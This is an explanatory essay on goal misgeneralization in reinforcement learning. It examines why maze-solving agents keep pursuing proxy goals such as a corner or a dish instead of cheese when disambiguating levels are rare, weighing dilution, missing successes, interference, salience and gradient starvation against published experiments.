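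There is a strong case for this explanation. The mouse did learn to seek the cheese when disambiguating mazes were common. No maze rewards the corner over the cheese, so it seems that enough evidence from reward should teach the mouse to seek the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe the problem this way when they credit regret-based training with amplifying the signal from rare levels, although they do not analyse why that signal is weak.

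Rare mazes give too little learning signal partly because they contribute little to each update. A mouse that already heads for the corner may also hardly ever find the cheese in these mazes, so it has few successes to learn from. And learning in the common mazes may undo what the mouse learns in the rare ones. These problems call for different remedies, so it matters which of them kept the mouse going to the corner.

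### Dilution

PPO adjusts the network by following a gradient, which gives the change in average return for a small change in each parameter. The average return is a weighted sum over the two kinds of level, so the gradient is too:

gradient = (1 − α) × (gradient from ambiguous levels) + α × (gradient from disambiguating levels)

When α is 0.001, the ambiguous levels have 999 times the weight of the disambiguating ones.

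At low α, the agent sees few disambiguating mazes. A cheese-world run uses about 1.6 million mazes, in about 6,100 rounds of 256. At an α of 0.01, an average round contains two or three disambiguating mazes. At 0.001, one turns up about once every four rounds, and the rounds in between contain no evidence that the corner is the wrong goal. At 0.00001, one turns up about every 390 rounds.

Dilution slows learning but doesn't stop it. If the mouse learned the same amount from each disambiguating maze regardless of the other mazes in the batch, doubling the training would make up for halving their share. Dilution should also ease as training proceeds, because the gradient from the ambiguous mazes shrinks once the mouse has mastered them, and the rare mazes then account for more of the total. The mice were trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each update by the recent size of the gradients,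 so the updates don't necessarily shrink in proportion. But the common mazes still add random noise, which can hide a weak signal.

Rarity can cause failures even without a proxy goal. In *Zipfian environments for Reinforcement Learning*, Chan, Lampinen and colleagues (2022) placed agents in a simulated room where some of 50 objects appeared far more often than others. One agent was almost perfect when tested on the training mixture, but succeeded less than 60 per cent of the time with the ten rarest objects. The simplest task was to lift a named object from a choice of three. Random choices would be right a third of the time, so the agent almost certainly had enough successes to learn from, and dilution is a more likely cause of the failures.

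The comparison with the mouse is imperfect because an agent can learn the name of a rare object only when that object appears, whereas a mouse that learns to approach cheese in the corner could do the same elsewhere. Rarity alone should therefore hinder the mouse less.

### Missing successes

In most disambiguating mazes, an agent that confidently seeks the corner goes there on nearly every attempt and earns nothing. PPO learns from differences between outcomes, and these attempts produce hardly any.

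The mouse can learn from failure only if it sometimes tries an alternative that works. PPO makes a move less probable when the outcome is worse than predicted, but the probabilities of the four moves must add up to one, so lowering one raises the others. If every move leads to the same zero return, these changes cancel out on average.

Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved a general result of this kind. For a single input to a language model, they showed that

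size of gradient ≤ 6 × L × K × σ^(2/3)

where L is the length of the output in tokens (words or pieces of words), K measures how strongly the network's outputs respond to changes in its parameters, and σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the outputs the model might give. If nearly all of these earn the same reward, σ is close to zero and so is the gradient, even if the reward is far below the best possible. The same bound holds for PPO at the start of each round of updates.

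An episode fits the set-up of Razin and colleagues if the maze is the input, the sequence of moves is the output and the return is the reward. They did not study mazes, but the mapping works because the maze is deterministic, so the moves determine the return.

Adam does not solve the problem of vanishing gradients for individual inputs, because it rescales the combined gradient of the batch rather than each input's gradient. A maze that contributes almost nothing to the combined gradient still contributes almost nothing after rescaling. Razin and colleagues used Adam in their main experiments, and the problem persisted.

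Because the theorem applies to one input at a time, the mouse's average success rate can make the learning signal look stronger than it is. A corner-seeker collects the cheese by accident in about a tenth of the disambiguating mazes, mostly those where the cheese lies on the mouse's route to the corner. It succeeds nearly every time in those mazes and nearly always fails in the others. Its return barely varies within either kind of maze, so neither provides much gradient.

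### How quickly the signal fades

A model with one parameter shows how dilution and missing successes combine. Suppose that a parameter z determines the probability p that the mouse reaches the cheese in a disambiguating maze:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If success pays 1 and failure 0, the average return in the disambiguating mazes is p. Its slope with respect to z is p(1 − p), so these mazes contribute αp(1 − p) to the gradient. With α at 0.001 and p at 0.01, this is 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.99, or about 0.00001. If a similar parameter gives the mouse a success rate of 0.9 in the ambiguous mazes, they contribute 0.999 × 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.09. The signal from the disambiguating mazes is about 9,000 times weaker.

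Most of that difference comes from dilution, which accounts for a factor of about 1,000. The low success rate accounts for a factor of about nine, but this rises to about 900 if the mouse becomes more confident and its success rate falls to 0.0001.

In the same model, if z follows the gradient, p rises at a rate proportional to αp²(1 − p)². If p starts small, the time needed to recover to a success rate of one half is roughly proportional to 1/(αp), where p is the starting value. Cutting the initial success rate to a tenth therefore delays learning about as much as cutting α to a tenth.

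Supervised training, which shows the learner the correct answer, doesn't have this problem. The slope of the usual training objective is 1 − p, which is largest when p is close to zero. Razin and colleagues proved that, for simple linear models, reinforcement learning needs time at least proportional to 1/σ², while the time for supervised training grows only with the logarithm of 1/σ.

They also checked that the cause was not just bad luck in sampling. They first trained image and text classifiers to spread their guesses over several labels for each example, then rewarded only the one correct label. For some examples, the correct label was not among those the classifier had learned to guess. With so few labels, they could calculate the exact gradient, so the result did not depend on whether the classifier happened to sample the correct label. Reinforcement learning still failed to reach a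 high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, while supervised training quickly succeeded.

This resembles the mouse's situation, because the classifier has to reverse a behaviour it has already learned. An untrained mouse moves more or less at random and sometimes reaches the cheese by chance. Successes become scarce only once it has learned to head for the corner, so the disambiguating mazes it meets before then may matter most. If it learns this within the first twentieth of training, it will have met about 80 of those mazes at an α of 0.001, 800 at 0.01 and 8,000 at 0.1. It could learn this earlier or later, but the example shows how rarity could cause successes to disappear.

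The maze experiments provide some evidence that a lack of reward can stop learning. In a separate experiment, Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeatedly trained mice on the levels where they earned the lowest return, and the mice performed poorly even in ambiguous mazes. In Cheese in the Corner, the cheese was out of reach in about 80 per cent of the stored levels for most values of α. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the mice failed mainly because they never received a reward in the selected levels, which left them without a training signal. This is an extreme case, since most of those mazes had no reachable reward.

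### Language models that fail every attempt

A lack of successful attempts has become a familiar problem in training language models to reason. A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group average. If every answer is wrong, the rewards are all equal and produce no gradient.

*Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the probability that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones:

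1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

where p is the chance that a single answer is right. For small p this is about Gp. With eight attempts and a success rate of 1 per cent, only about 8 per cent of groups provide any signal.

Such questions are common. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave a small language model 32 attempts at each problem in a mathematics collection, and it failed every attempt on more than half of the problems. *VeriGate* (2026) reports that many questions with no successful answers still had none after a full pass of GRPO through the training data. According to *QuestA* (2025), by the end of training models tend to either solve a given question reliably or never solve it.

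*What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) reports the closest parallel to a surviving proxy. Prakash and Buvanesh asked a language model to find a route from the centre of a star-shaped network to a named endpoint. The hard networks had ten branches of ten nodes each, and the model never solved one at the start. They then trained it on equal numbers of hard networks and easy ones with two branches. The model often learned to explore just two branches before answering, which works in the easy networks but usually fails in the hard ones. Its average training reward levelled off at about 0.5.

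The model kept this shortcut even though half of the training data penalized it. Rarity cannot be the reason, so this is good evidence that a lack of successes alone can preserve a shortcut.

Prakash and Buvanesh also tried a mixture of four kinds of network in equal parts, including some of intermediate difficulty with five branches of five nodes. The share of hard networks fell to a quarter of the data, but the model learned to solve them, so more frequent exposure cannot explain the improvement. The model could succeed on the intermediate networks, and what it learned there carried over to the hard ones.

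*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar recovery with a different method. The model initially failed every attempt at some programming tasks, so the researchers gave it partial credit for each test its program passed. Once it occasionally succeeded, they switched to rewarding only complete solutions, and it learned to solve the tasks almost every time. Both results support the view that some successes can enable a learner to acquire a goal it had seemed unable to learn.

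The language models failed because the tasks were too hard for them, whereas a corner-seeking mouse can already navigate a maze but fails because it rarely tries going to the cheese. Random exploration should also work better in a small maze than in a language model's enormous space of possible answers. Razin and colleagues found that a bonus for more random outputs did not help their language models, and Qu and colleagues found that such a bonus destabilized training. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether more exploration would help the mouse.

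### Competition from the common levels

Besides outweighing the rare levels, the common levels can make the agent worse at them. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) describes a mechanism that requires two conditions. Different parts of the agent's task must share parameters in a way that makes improving at one part harm another. The agent must also learn from data that its current policy generates, so that it gets little useful experience of whatever it does badly.

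Their simplest example has two situations, two possible actions and a different correct action in each situation. One parameter affects the choice in both. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities of choosing correctly in the first and second situations, and let g₁ = J₁(1 − J₁) and g₂ = J₂(1 − J₂). When the agent follows the gradient,

rate of change of J₁ = 2g₁² − g₁g₂

The first term is the improvement from the agent's successes in the first situation. The second is the harm that learning the second situation does through the shared parameter. If J₁ is 0.01 and J₂ is 0.5, the first term is about 0.0002 and the second about 0.0025, so the agent gets worse at the first situation. This continues until J₂ is above 0.98. The agent can then start to improve at the first situation, but very slowly, because it hardly ever succeeds there.

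The competition between the two situations becomes much more lopsided when one of them is rare. Schaul and colleagues give them equal weight. If the first has a weight of only 0.001, to represent a rare level, then in the same calculation J₁ falls until J₂ is above 99.99 per cent.

The effect requires both conditions. In this example, it disappears if the agent uses separate parameters for the two situations, chooses its training actions at random, or is trained with supervised learning. Schaul and colleagues caution that such stalls are not universal in deep reinforcement learning, perhaps because common training techniques happen to prevent them.

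Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model trained on one easy and one hard problem. With an unrelated easy problem added, the model learned the hard one much more slowly than it did training on the hard one alone. An easy problem closely related to the hard one did much less harm and may have helped slightly. Dilution alone would not explain this difference, because both easy problems took up the same share of training and were about equally difficult.

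A larger experiment mixed 256 easy problems with 256 hard ones. The model improved faster on the hard problems at first, but levelled off below what it achieved by training on the hard problems alone. Prakash and Buvanesh, however, found that suitable easier tasks made a hard one learnable. Easier tasks can evidently help or hinder, depending on whether the skills they teach carry over to the hard ones.

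Success rates don't fully determine which tasks dominate training. In *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) found that some tasks produced much larger gradients than others. This biased the updates towards those tasks, but their performance didn't improve more as a result. Neither rewards nor advantages explained the differences in gradient size. The p(1 − p) formula is therefore only a rough guide to the balance between tasks in a real network.

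None of these papers is about proxy goals, so applying ray interference to the mouse is an inference. The ambiguous mazes would be the well-learned situation and the disambiguating mazes the neglected one. But the two kinds of maze need not conflict, because a change that draws the mouse towards the cheese helps in both. Only a change that draws it towards the corner helps in the ambiguous mazes while harming performance in the disambiguating ones. Interference is therefore likely only if the network is already improving mainly by learning to reach the corner. That would need a separate explanation, such as gradient starvation, in which learning one feature leaves little gradient for another.

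Schaul and colleagues suggest looking for interference by tracking each part of the task separately and checking whether progress on one part stalls while the other improves, then resumes. The main maze results are scores from the end of training, so they cannot show this pattern. In Cheese on a Dish, mice trained at an α of 0.001 gradually recovered in longer runs, but simple dilution could also produce a late recovery.

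### Why the dish should have been harder than the corner

The two cheese worlds test the missing-success mechanism. Touching the dish ends the episode, but a mouse that reaches an empty corner after 15 steps still has 113 steps left. It may wander off and find the cheese by accident, especially since it has rarely been in the corner without the episode ending.

Accidental successes should therefore be rarer in the dish world. Yet the dish world needed fewer disambiguating levels, with a threshold of about 1 per cent compared with 10 per cent in the corner world. If accidental successes determined whether the mouse learned the intended goal, the dish world should have needed more.

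This is evidence against the idea that a lack of successes after the mouse adopts the proxy sets the threshold. It does not rule the mechanism out, because the worlds differ in other ways that could outweigh the effect. One of these differences, the dish's extra prominence in the mouse's input, should have made the dish world even harder.

Other differences favour the dish world. Because the dish moves from maze to maze, the mouse may learn to approach both objects, and so sometimes choose the cheese when the two are apart. In the corner world's ambiguous mazes, the mouse can ignore the cheese. A dish-seeker may therefore succeed more often at first in the disambiguating mazes than a corner-seeker, even though it gets no second chance after touching the dish.

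Ending the episode may also give the mouse more attempts. In the tests, mice replayed the same maze until their 512 steps ran out. If training worked the same way, a mouse that took ten steps to reach the dish could make about 12 attempts in 128 steps, while a mouse that sat in an empty corner would make only one. A mouse with a slight tendency to choose the cheese would then have many more chances to earn a reward.

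Successes in the dish world may also be more informative. The mouse must reach the cheese before the dish to get it, so the reward reinforces the right choice. In the corner world, the mouse may go to the corner first and find the cheese only after a long walk. With the PPO settings used, the credit that an unexpected reward gives to earlier moves falls by about 5 per cent per step, so a move made 60 steps earlier directly receives only about 4 per cent of it. Such a success does little to discourage going to the corner first.

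The comparison is also statistically weak because the thresholds are coarse and the dish world had few mice. A cleaner test would compare Cheese in the Corner with a version where reaching an empty corner ends the episode. In both versions, the mouse would move to a new maze after every episode and get the same number of attempts. If accidental successes after reaching the corner help the mouse learn, removing them should raise the share of disambiguating levels it needs.

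## Third explanation: the proxy is easier to notice and learn

A corner-seeking mouse gets little practice at reaching cheese elsewhere because it already seeks the corner, so the lack of practice doesn't explain why it started. Its reward gave it no reason to start either, so the most likely explanation is that the proxy is easier to learn with this particular network and learning algorithm.

Langosco and colleagues give two reasons why a proxy may be easier to learn than the intended goal. It may depend on simpler features, or on features that the network favours. It may also be denser, meaning the agent achieves it more often than the intended goal. They compare this with evolution, which selects for leaving descendants but has produced humans who care more about food and love.

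Density fits Keys and Chests best. Chests are plentiful in the ambiguous mazes, so a reward usually follows soon after the mouse picks up a key. A part of the agent called the critic predicts the return for PPO. Once the critic predicts a reward after a key, PPO can reinforce picking up the key before the mouse has opened any chest. Density cannot explain the failures in the two cheese worlds, because the mouse achieves both goals on the same step in every ambiguous maze there.

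The critic in CoinRun also provides some evidence that the learner's biases matter. Langosco and colleagues compared its predictions for images with and without a coin. It predicted much higher returns near the end wall, and the coin made no discernible difference. But the policy kept moving right even when it could pass through the wall. The policy and the critic learned different proxies from the same experience, so the experience alone did not determine which proxy each learned.

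### Drawing the dish six times

Salience is how readily a given learner picks up a feature, as distinct from how well that feature predicts reward. The mouse's input in Cheese on a Dish is made up of grids called channels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied salience directly by giving the dish D identical channels and the cheese only one. The extra copies add no information and leave the mazes, the reward and the best policy unchanged. The main experiments used six dish channels to produce a clear case of goal misgeneralization.

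With D = 1, mice trained by domain randomization were fairly robust even when α was small. Additional dish channels made them significantly more likely to fail. Regret-based training, which concentrates on mazes where the mouse falls far short of the best return, performed about equally well and selected disambiguating mazes about equally often whatever the number of channels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that extra channels may change how the mouse responds to these mazes, but do not stop the training method from detecting the mouse's poor performance there.

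A simplified model of the mouse shows why copies could matter. Suppose the mouse's attraction to a square is a weighted sum of the object channels, and all the weights start at zero. Each time the mouse finds the cheese on the dish, training raises all the weights equally. With six dish channels and one cheese channel, the dish ends up with six sevenths of the total attraction, compared with half if each object had one channel. A real network is more complicated, but its first layer also computes weighted sums of the channels, so copies should have a similar effect there.

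This is the best evidence for the third explanation because the researchers set the salience in advance and changed nothing else. Ignoring the cheese loses the same return whatever D is, so a fixed tolerance ε would allow the same policies in every case. The mouse also meets the same number of disambiguating mazes, so dilution cannot explain the difference. A lack of successes may still contribute, since a mouse more determined to reach the dish finds the cheese less often, but in that case the dish's salience causes the lack of successes.

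For D = 1, a moderate score at a very small α could come from indifference rather than a learned preference for cheese. A mouse equally attracted to both objects would tend to go to the nearer one, and so would reach the cheese first in about half of the test mazes. Even so, the extra channels made the mouse more likely to choose the dish.

### Can salience outweigh better evidence?

When the cheese is always on the dish, the two predict reward equally well, so a small difference in salience can decide which one the agent learns to pursue. When the mixture includes disambiguating mazes, the cheese predicts reward better. If α is 1 per cent, the dish marks the right square in about 99 per cent of mazes, while the cheese marks it in all of them. The agent can still learn the proxy, but only if the dish's salience outweighs this small disadvantage.

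Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, found that salience can make classifiers rely too much on a less predictive feature. They generated data in which two features predicted a label, the better one correctly 90 per cent of the time. They made the worse feature more salient by scaling it up in the input, and they treat copying a feature as another way to make it more salient. When the worse feature was right 85 per cent of the time and had 64 times the scale, networks relied on it more than the statistically best classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks and relatively small in linear models.

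They found the same bias in an image classifier that could use the colour of a circle or the colour of a square. When the circle was larger, the classifier relied too heavily on its colour, even though the square's colour was the better predictor. These experiments make it plausible that a very salient dish could outweigh a one-point difference in reliability. The comparison is imperfect because neither feature in the experiments was fully reliable, whereas a mouse that followed the cheese would never be wrong.

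There is similar evidence from reinforcement learning with language models. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents learned to call a tool when they saw a superficial cue in the prompt, without working out whether the task needed it. Some cues were easier to learn than others, depending partly on how well the cue's meaning matched the tool. The shortcut also became stronger as the cue and the task became more closely correlated. Agents could learn it from an imperfect cue, but it largely disappeared when the correlation fell below about 80 per cent.

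Simplicity may work much like salience. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats supervised learning as a search for the shortest description of the data. The description consists of a rule and whatever the rule fails to predict. A simple but imperfect rule gives the shortest description until there are enough exceptions to justify a more complex rule. In the paper's experiments, neural networks moved from simple shortcuts to more complex features in the order the theory predicts.

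The same reasoning would give the mouse a threshold. Suppose "go to the cheese" takes K more bits to describe than "go to the corner", and each disambiguating maze adds b bits of exceptions to the corner rule. With N training mazes, the cheese rule gives the shorter description when

α × N × b > K

If the extra complexity were worth 50,000 exceptions, a mouse that trained on 1.6 million mazes would switch from the proxy to the intended goal at an α of about 3 per cent. The 50,000 figure is invented, and the theory concerns supervised learning, but the example shows how an agent could learn an easier proxy at a low α and not at a higher one.

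### Gradient starvation

The mouse learns the proxy sooner because the proxy is easier to notice, but it could still learn to seek the cheese later. Gradient starvation, in which learning one feature leaves little gradient for others, would slow that later learning.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for the way frequent features slow a classifier's learning of infrequent ones. In one example, an infrequent feature occurred in only one class and so identified that class with certainty. When the feature appeared alone, the trained network still gave the correct class a probability of at most 72 per cent.

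Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, developed a more general theory. A classifier learns most from examples it still gets wrong. Once it can classify an example confidently using one feature, little error remains to teach it a second feature. Let s₁ be the strength of the first feature and z₂* the network's response to the second feature at the end of training. The first feature starves the second if

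dz₂* / d(s₁²) < 0

Strengthening the first feature therefore weakens the network's final response to the second. They prove this for a simplified model with two coupled features when the first is stronger. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength" here combines salience with predictive power, so the theorem does not isolate the effect of salience.

Pezeshki and colleagues also trained a small network to separate two groups of points on a plane. The network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. They then shifted the points slightly so that the horizontal position alone was just enough to separate the groups. A network trained on the new points ignored the vertical position. Longer training did not change this, and neither did several common forms of regularization or a switch to Adam.

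A similar process could keep the mouse from learning about the cheese. In the earlier one-parameter model, the gradient from the ambiguous mazes falls from 0.09 to about 0.001 as the success rate rises from 0.9 to 0.999. A mouse that almost always reaches the dish therefore learns about 90 times less from these mazes, including about the cheese on the dish, than one that reaches it 90% of the time.

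The disambiguating mazes would correct a classifier, but an agent that confidently seeks the dish succeeds in them too rarely to learn much. Gradient starvation in the common mazes and the lack of successes in the rare ones could therefore reinforce each other. This is an inference, because the theorem covers classifiers and nobody has measured gradient starvation in the maze worlds.

### Goals learned first tend to persist

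Brown and Young provide more direct evidence about how an agent's early goals affect its later ones. They trained agents with PPO in 8-by-8 mazes, where each had to reach an object with a particular colour and shape. Some agents had one goal object throughout. Others trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. This produced 108 agents. Another 190 trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze for at least part of training.

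The researchers then offered each agent pairs of objects and recorded which it reached first. The 24 objects, including some with colours and shapes that had never been goals, made 276 pairs, and each agent played 100 episodes with each pair. Each agent's choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the pairs, correctly predicted the preferred object in about 90 per cent of the remaining pairs that had a clear favourite.

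Some features influenced these choices much more than others. An agent trained to reach a red cross mainly sought crosses, but one trained to reach a red diamond mainly sought red objects. Shape generally mattered more than colour. Crosses were the most salient feature, and black, also the colour of the walls, was the least.

Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, even though neither feature earned any reward in the second stage. When the two goal objects shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned much less about the new one. For instance, an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red more, but valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

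#### A model of how salience divides the credit

Brown and Young explain these results with a model they call latent policy gradients. It gives every feature a value, and an object's value v is the sum of the values of its features. If the maze contains only that object, the agent reaches it with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−v))

The value of feature i is sᵢwᵢ, where sᵢ is its salience and wᵢ is a hidden variable that changes during training. This is the simplest version of the model, in which training on one feature does not directly affect the value of another. The objective rewards a high p, but it also includes a bonus for randomness, whose size is set by τ (tau). For each feature of the goal object, following the gradient gives

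rate of change of wᵢ = (1 − τv) × p(1 − p) × sᵢ

Learning stops when v reaches 1/τ. A feature's salience sᵢ makes wᵢ change faster and also multiplies wᵢ, so the feature's value grows in proportion to sᵢ².

Suppose a goal object has two features with saliences of 1 and 2, and both hidden variables start at zero. By the end of training, the hidden variables are 1/(5τ) and 2/(5τ). Multiplying each by its salience gives values of 1/(5τ) and 4/(5τ), so the more salient feature accounts for four fifths of the total. With τ at 0.7, close to the fitted figure, the values are about 0.29 and 1.14. An agent choosing between an object with only the first feature and one with only the second would pick the second about 70 per cent of the time.

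In the same model, six identical channels have the same effect as a salience of √6, so the dish gets six sevenths of the value, as it did for the simplified mouse.

The model also reproduces the effects of earlier training. Let V be 1/τ and suppose all features are equally salient. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of V/2 each. When training then moves to a red cross, the red cross is already worth V/2 because it is red, so the second stage adds only another V/2, split equally between red and cross. Red ends at 3V/4, diamond stays at V/2 and cross reaches only V/4, half of what it would have gained without the first stage.

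The full model allows features to affect one another, and it uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young tested it on training pipelines they had left out of the fitting. Its average error was 0.153 on a standard statistic for comparing probabilities, compared with 0.368 for random guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so earlier stages mattered. However, a version that left out the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, almost the same as the full model. The order of training explains only a small part of the differences between agents, even though it has a clear effect when two goals share a feature.

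#### Would this happen within a single training run?

The mouse's training has no separate stages. But if the mouse learns to approach the dish early on, the value it already gives the dish would leave less to learn about the cheese, much as red left less to learn about the cross.

Other work on reinforcement learning has found that early experience can have lasting effects. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe agents that overfit their first experiences and then learn poorly from later ones. In one experiment, too much training on the first interactions permanently damaged an agent's learning. In another, an affected agent collected data that was good enough to learn from, but could not make use of it.

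*Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, notes that researchers have since turned from early overfitting to more measurable causes, such as neurons that stop responding. These causes would make it harder for a network to learn anything new, whether or not it had learned a proxy. They are probably not the main reason for Brown and Young's results, because the agents usually recovered quickly after the goal changed, learning the new task while keeping some of their old preferences.

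### The same training can produce different preferences

Salience also depends on details that a human observer might overlook. The mouse that Langosco and colleagues trained chose a yellow gem over a red line, so it seemed to respond more to colour than to shape. Brown and Young generally found the opposite.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) investigated this by training more than 1,000 agents. The researchers first noticed that shrinking the original images to the size the agent received made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so the agent could not always see the object it was supposedly rejecting. Each maze square was 16 by 16 pixels in Brown and Young's images, but only two or three pixels across in the largest of the original mazes. This may be one reason why shape mattered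 more to Brown and Young's agents.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek then built a smaller maze in which both objects were always visible, and trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line. The agents differed only in their random seed, which determined their initial network weights and training levels. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred a green line to the gem.

The explanation lies largely in how a computer represents colour. An image has separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a combination of red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either the red or the green channel. One that relies on the green channel will recognize a green line but not a red one. It is only looking for green, but a human might conclude that it prefers shape when it chooses the green line and colour when it passes over the red one.

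To check this, the researchers removed the background textures and trained another 100 agents. These agents split roughly evenly between choosing a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference. An agent's choice between the two lines explained about 56 per cent of the variation in how often it chose a yellow gem over a red line. The colour channel therefore accounts for much, but not all, of the apparent preference between colour and shape. One agent preferred a green line to a red line, and a red line to a yellow gem, so it had probably also learned something about shape.

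Another result remains unexplained. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, so the line was visible only in the red channel. They expected no goal misgeneralization, but when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued the line and about half the gem.

None of the training levels in this study disambiguated colour from shape, so even a small effect of the seed could determine which one the agent learned. With a few disambiguating levels, seeds might matter less. But if the seed can determine which feature an agent learns first, it could also affect how many disambiguating levels the agent needs to learn the intended goal.

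### Why the corner is hard to explain

The corner is the most difficult case for this explanation. No channel marks it, while the cheese has a channel of its own. Yet the corner persisted as a goal to a higher α than the dish, which has six channels. The opposite should have happened if prominence in the input decided which goal the mouse learned. Keys also persisted to a higher α than the dish, although the chests and the uncollected keys have one channel each.

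A defender of the explanation can reply that the corner is easy to learn for a different reason, which is that it is always in the same place. A corner-seeker can ignore the cheese channel and learn routes to only one destination, while a cheese-seeker has to learn routes to every open square. This is plausible and fits the idea that networks tend to learn simpler rules. But we already know that the corner goal persisted, and we could easily find a reason why any proxy that persisted was easy to learn.

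Brown and Young's saliences have a milder form of the same problem, because they come from the agents' choices. The model's success on new pipelines shows that these saliences are useful for prediction, but it doesn't explain why a cross is more salient than a diamond. Their agents also never trained on a mixture of common ambiguous levels and rare disambiguating ones. Some trained with an unrewarded object beside the goal, but it was there throughout that stage. The study is therefore good evidence that salience and early training shape an agent's goals, but it does not show how much contrary evidence would overcome them.

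Researchers could avoid the circularity by measuring how easy each goal is to learn before they mix the levels. They could reward one group of mice for reaching the corner and another for reaching cheese placed anywhere, then compare how long each group takes to learn. They could also repeat the channel experiment in Cheese in the Corner, this time with six copies of the cheese channel. If the mouse ignores the cheese partly because it is hard to notice, the extra copies should reduce the share of disambiguating mazes the mouse needs in order to learn to seek the cheese.

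## Does the rarity of the levels matter, or the size of the total loss?

If a proxy can survive whenever its average loss α × L is small enough, disambiguating levels don't have to be rare. A proxy that earns nothing in 1 per cent of levels loses as much on average as one that earns 1 per cent too little in every level. If training tolerates a small average loss, both proxies could survive, but if proxies survive because the agent seldom meets disambiguating levels, only the first should.

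The main maze experiments varied α but not the loss per level, so they can't show whether rarity or total loss matters. Some other experiments varied both α and the loss per level, but none cleanly separated their effects.

### Cheese near the corner

In the most relevant experiment, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the top-right corner of the maze. They trained agents with regions from 1 to 16 squares wide, then tested them with the cheese anywhere in the maze. The test reward rose as the region grew, but the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The mazes ranged from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares, so the widest region covered about 41 per cent of the largest maze and all of many smaller ones.

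Suppose the region is five squares wide and the cheese is equally likely to be on any of its 25 squares. The cheese is then away from the exact corner in 24 mazes out of 25, or 96 per cent. (Walls occupy some of the squares, so the true share is a little lower.)

Now suppose that a mouse always runs to the exact corner first and then turns back for the cheese. Ignoring walls, the cheese is four steps from the corner on average, so the round trip adds eight steps. Langosco and colleagues set the discount γ at 0.999, which gives

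average loss = 1 − 0.999⁸ ≈ 0.008

or 0.8 per cent of the return. This is the same average loss as in a mixture where the proxy earns nothing in 0.8 per cent of levels. It is also very close to the loss of a corner-seeking mouse in Cheese in the Corner when α is 1 per cent, which loses roughly 0.8 in one maze out of a hundred.

The figure is approximate. These mazes have no loops, so the path between two neighbouring squares can be long, and a 40-step detour would reduce the discounted return by 3.9 per cent. The discount factor matters even more, since at 0.99 the eight-step detour would reduce the return by 7.7 per cent.

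The cheese was away from the corner in 96 per cent of levels in one experiment and 1 per cent in the other, yet the average loss from ignoring this was about the same, and a location proxy survived in both. This is weaker evidence than it looks that the total loss matters and rarity doesn't, because the calculation assumes that the mouse visits the exact corner first, and such a mouse would not fail the test in the way the real ones did.

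| Behaviour | Average loss in training with a 5-by-5 region | Result when the cheese is far from the corner |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the exact corner and stay there | About 96% | Misses the cheese |
| Go to the exact corner, then fetch the cheese from wherever it is | About 0.8% | Collects the cheese late |
| Head for the region, then look for the cheese there | Close to 0 | Misses the cheese |
| Go straight to the cheese | 0 | Collects the cheese |

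Training would quickly eliminate a mouse that stayed in the corner. A mouse that visited the corner and then fetched the cheese from anywhere would be slow in the test but otherwise do well. Only a mouse that heads for the region and looks for the cheese there would get a high reward in training and a low one in the test.

That behaviour loses almost nothing in training. It may sometimes lead the mouse into the wrong branch of the maze, but the cheese is always in the region. Although 96 per cent of the training levels distinguish the intended goal from the proxy "reach the exact corner", hardly any distinguish it from "go to the region, then look". The experiment then resembles the original CoinRun demonstration, and even a perfect optimizer could learn to ignore cheese outside the region.

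### Did the mouse go to the region and then look?

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues examined the mouse that Langosco and colleagues had trained with a 5-by-5 region. They placed the cheese anywhere in the maze and selected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the corner separated at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71 per cent of them.

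A mouse that noticed cheese only after arriving in the region would not succeed that often. Some of the successes may have come from small mazes or from cheese near the corner, where the test resembled training. But the mouse also left the route to the corner to fetch cheese elsewhere.

Mini and colleagues could partly predict whether the mouse would go to the cheese or the corner. A simple statistical model predicted its choice correctly in 82 per cent of mazes, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing "cheese". The model used three measurements: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the number of steps from the fork to the cheese, and the straight-line distance between those two points.

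Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese still helped predict whether the mouse would pursue the cheese after they accounted for the number of steps. Return cannot explain this, because discounting depends only on the number of steps. They conclude that the mouse becomes more likely to pursue the cheese when it is visually close. They found mostly consistent results in more than a dozen networks trained with other cheese regions.

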